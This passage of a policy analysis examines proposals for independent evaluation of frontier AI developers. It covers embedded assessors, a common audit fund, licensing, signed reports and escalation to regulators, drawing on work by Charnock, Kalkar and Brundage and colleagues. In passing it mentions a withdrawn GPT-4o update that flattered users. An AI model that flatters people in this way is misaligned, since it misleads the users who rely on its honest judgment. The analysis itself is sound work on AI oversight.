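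Apollo's work at OpenAI falls somewhere between the two. Its access to the models and training records looks like level 2, but level 2 also requires interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff, and records of how the company made its decisions. Mother Jones reported that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Charnock and colleagues describe terms that would be much harder for a company to control. Assessors would be present continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work. The company would normally grant requests for more information and have to explain any refusal to the assessors. At least once a quarter, the assessors would publish a detailed report on their findings, evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet dealt with. The company could redact sensitive information,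 but not a finding that merely made it look bad. The assessors would keep control of the text and say whether any redactions affected their conclusions.

The company would also have to make one senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable for the response. It would publish which recommendations it accepted, a timetable for carrying them out, its reasons for rejecting any others, and regular progress updates. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

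The duty to reply may be the most valuable part of these rules. METR expected Anthropic to correct two details after the February review, but Anthropic didn't have to say whether it would redesign the survey. Under the rules, a named executive would have been responsible for a public answer. The executive might still play down the problem, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, but anyone could compare the answer with the criticism.

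Developers worry most about security. An assessor who works on site sees some things by accident and could take a valuable method to a rival. Vetting, company laptops and a ban on taking copies home would reduce this risk. Companies accept similar risks when they let a potential buyer inspect confidential files before a merger. According to The Indian Express, the parties have also discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but require more assessors and make it harder for them to compare companies.

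Assessors are already scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff who focus on frontier AI. In January they put Apollo's staff at roughly 15 to 20, so unless it has grown a lot since, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are about a third of the organisation. Money is a smaller obstacle, because even $4 million a year would be less than 1% of revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and graduate students to take part in audits, and warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply would encourage auditors to cut corners.

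Assessors also need a guarantee because companies can go back on promises in private negotiations. Amodei said in September that assessors should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. In the talks that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly both sought strict control, though Anthropic later softened its position. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports, according to The Indian Express.

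Formal control over a report's text isn't enough if the assessor has to worry about whether developers will invite outsiders in again. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, but said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Assessors with a legal right of access would have much less reason to worry about this.

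### Payment through a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues have a detailed plan for taking assessors' pay out of developers' hands. They want to avoid what happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Their scheme for independent verification organisations would work like this:

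1. A law requires developers to pay fees into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale.
2. An oversight body decides which organisations are qualified for which kinds of evaluation, and inspects their work.
3. Qualified organisations bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A separately governed fund administrator chooses among them, using a committee on which developers and bidders have no vote. The developer can object that an assessor has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
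5. The administrator pays the assessor for completing agreed stages of the work. A favourable result doesn't earn more, and neither does finding more faults.

The fund would have five budgets. The largest is presumably for evaluations, and a protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents. The other three would cover shared methods and new organisations, public reporting, and administration. Neither the funders nor the original assessor could block a repeat test, so the reserve could pay for something like the back-checks in Gujarat.

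A common fund could itself be captured. If its administrator favoured lenient assessors, or a government favoured assessors who shared its politics, evaluations of every developer would suffer at once. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms for the committee, a yearly independent audit of the fund and a public body to approve its budget. These rules would make capture easier to notice, though they couldn't rule it out. Most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any particular funding model, but they are interested in having insurers pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

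The fund would have made little difference in the three test cases. METR took no money from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it still depended on both companies for access. The fund would matter more for Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group when they agreed on the evaluation work. With a common fund, the administrator would have chosen the evaluator instead of Anthropic, and would have had to consider that relationship before assigning Accenture the work.

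Relying on donors also creates problems. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluation, which makes the organisations easy for critics to attack.

Apollo would benefit more from another part of the plan, an arbiter who makes binding decisions about access. Suppose Apollo wanted to interview an engineer whom OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI could offer an alternative, such as the engineer's written records, and the arbiter would decide whether that was enough. If Apollo still couldn't get what it needed, it could formally report that the evidence for OpenAI's claim was insufficient, so OpenAI couldn't get a passing result by withholding information.

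### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues also argue that current plans serve developers more than the people who use AI or live with its effects. Most of the new laws and bills are about catastrophic risk. A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent danger that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Employers and schools need evidence on other questions, such as whether a product treats job applicants fairly or teaches pupils accurately.

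They argue that whether a model needs an outside evaluation depends on how people use it. The same model might need one for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. The assessor of an AI tutor would need expertise in education as well as AI, and schools, teachers and parents would each receive findings they could use.

This is a fair criticism of the state laws. The kind of harm that made OpenAI withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update would rarely involve 50 casualties in one incident, so a law about catastrophes would have given little help to an in-house tester who had a bad feeling about the update.

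The criticism is less fair to Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to cover addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm as well as cyberattacks and stolen models. Both groups also have some stake in the work they recommend. Two of the Kalkar paper's four authors organise a project for testing AI in everyday use, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out frontier AI audits.

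Expanding the scope would worsen the shortage of assessors, at least at first. But evaluating an AI tutor requires teachers more than virologists, so the two kinds of work could draw partly on different people.

### Licensing or a personal signature

A licensing body could set standards for evaluators and stop incompetent or dishonest ones from practising. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with specialist endorsements, along with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Kalkar and colleagues would mix proficiency tests into evaluators' routine work, where feasible, so that they couldn't tell which cases were real. Both proposals target outside assessors, so in-house evaluators and analysts would need a separate rule.

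It is hard to know what the examination should test. METR, one of the most experienced organisations in the field, couldn't get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. A licence based on today's methods might reward people for applying them even where they don't work. Intellectual capture is another risk. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and opinions about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". If people from those circles wrote the examination, they might keep out those most likely to disagree with them.

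Requiring a signature would take less agreement than requiring a licence. The analyst responsible for a risk report could certify that it fairly described the evidence and the main objections, without guaranteeing its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing which found that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results. Anyone who had to sign Anthropic's survey summary would have had good reason to reread the five follow-up conversations, and might have noticed that one employee hadn't answered the question. But people can sincerely certify a weak argument, so a signature probably wouldn't have improved the survey itself.

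Executives might also use an analyst's signature to shift the blame for their own choices, so they should sign the decision separately and give reasons for any departure from the analyst's advice. A lawsuit over an AI disaster could cost outside auditors far more than they earned from the audit, so they might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice.

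### Escalation to government

The employees who signed the 2024 letter wanted an anonymous way to warn regulators and the public. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because the laws "focus on illegal activity", according to The Hindu's *Ex-OpenAI employees demand greater protection for whistleblowers*.

Charnock and colleagues propose a similar last resort for outside assessors. Assessors would take a serious concern first to the responsible executive and then to the board. If both failed to deal with it, the assessors could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Charnock and colleagues recommend the internal steps now and treat the government step as an extension, partly because developers might refuse to host assessors who could report them.

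That objection is persuasive as long as assessments are voluntary. Making them compulsory by law would mostly answer it, because developers could no longer avoid being reported by keeping assessors out. The receiving agency would still need staff who understood the reports, and it could easily receive too many reports. The law could limit the number by requiring reports only for events that are easy to verify, such as a company refusing assessors essential evidence or missing an agreed deadline for fixing a serious flaw.

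METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the February report wouldn't have met either condition. This seems right, because METR thought the argument was poor but the danger was very low, so publishing a criticism was a proportionate response. Korbak's dismissal is a better case for government involvement. OpenAI has never publicly shown what he did wrong, and a regulator could have examined the evidence without revealing the company's secrets.

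### What a clean audit can hide

All of these reforms could make people feel safer than they should. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, said it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside the test's specific settings. Charnock and colleagues warn that announcing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security if people took this as evidence that the company's practices were adequate.

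A clean audit result might mean little. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five developers has a serious hidden problem, and that a level 1 audit would find 30% of those problems and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that a developer has such a problem would fall only from 20% to about 15%. The result is even weaker evidence if the developer is deliberately hiding the problem, because a level 1 auditor mostly takes the company at its word. The public could end up worse off than with no audit if a clean result led a regulator to inspect the company less often.

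Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and safeguards. They want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and to withdraw or downgrade the conclusion when those conditions change.
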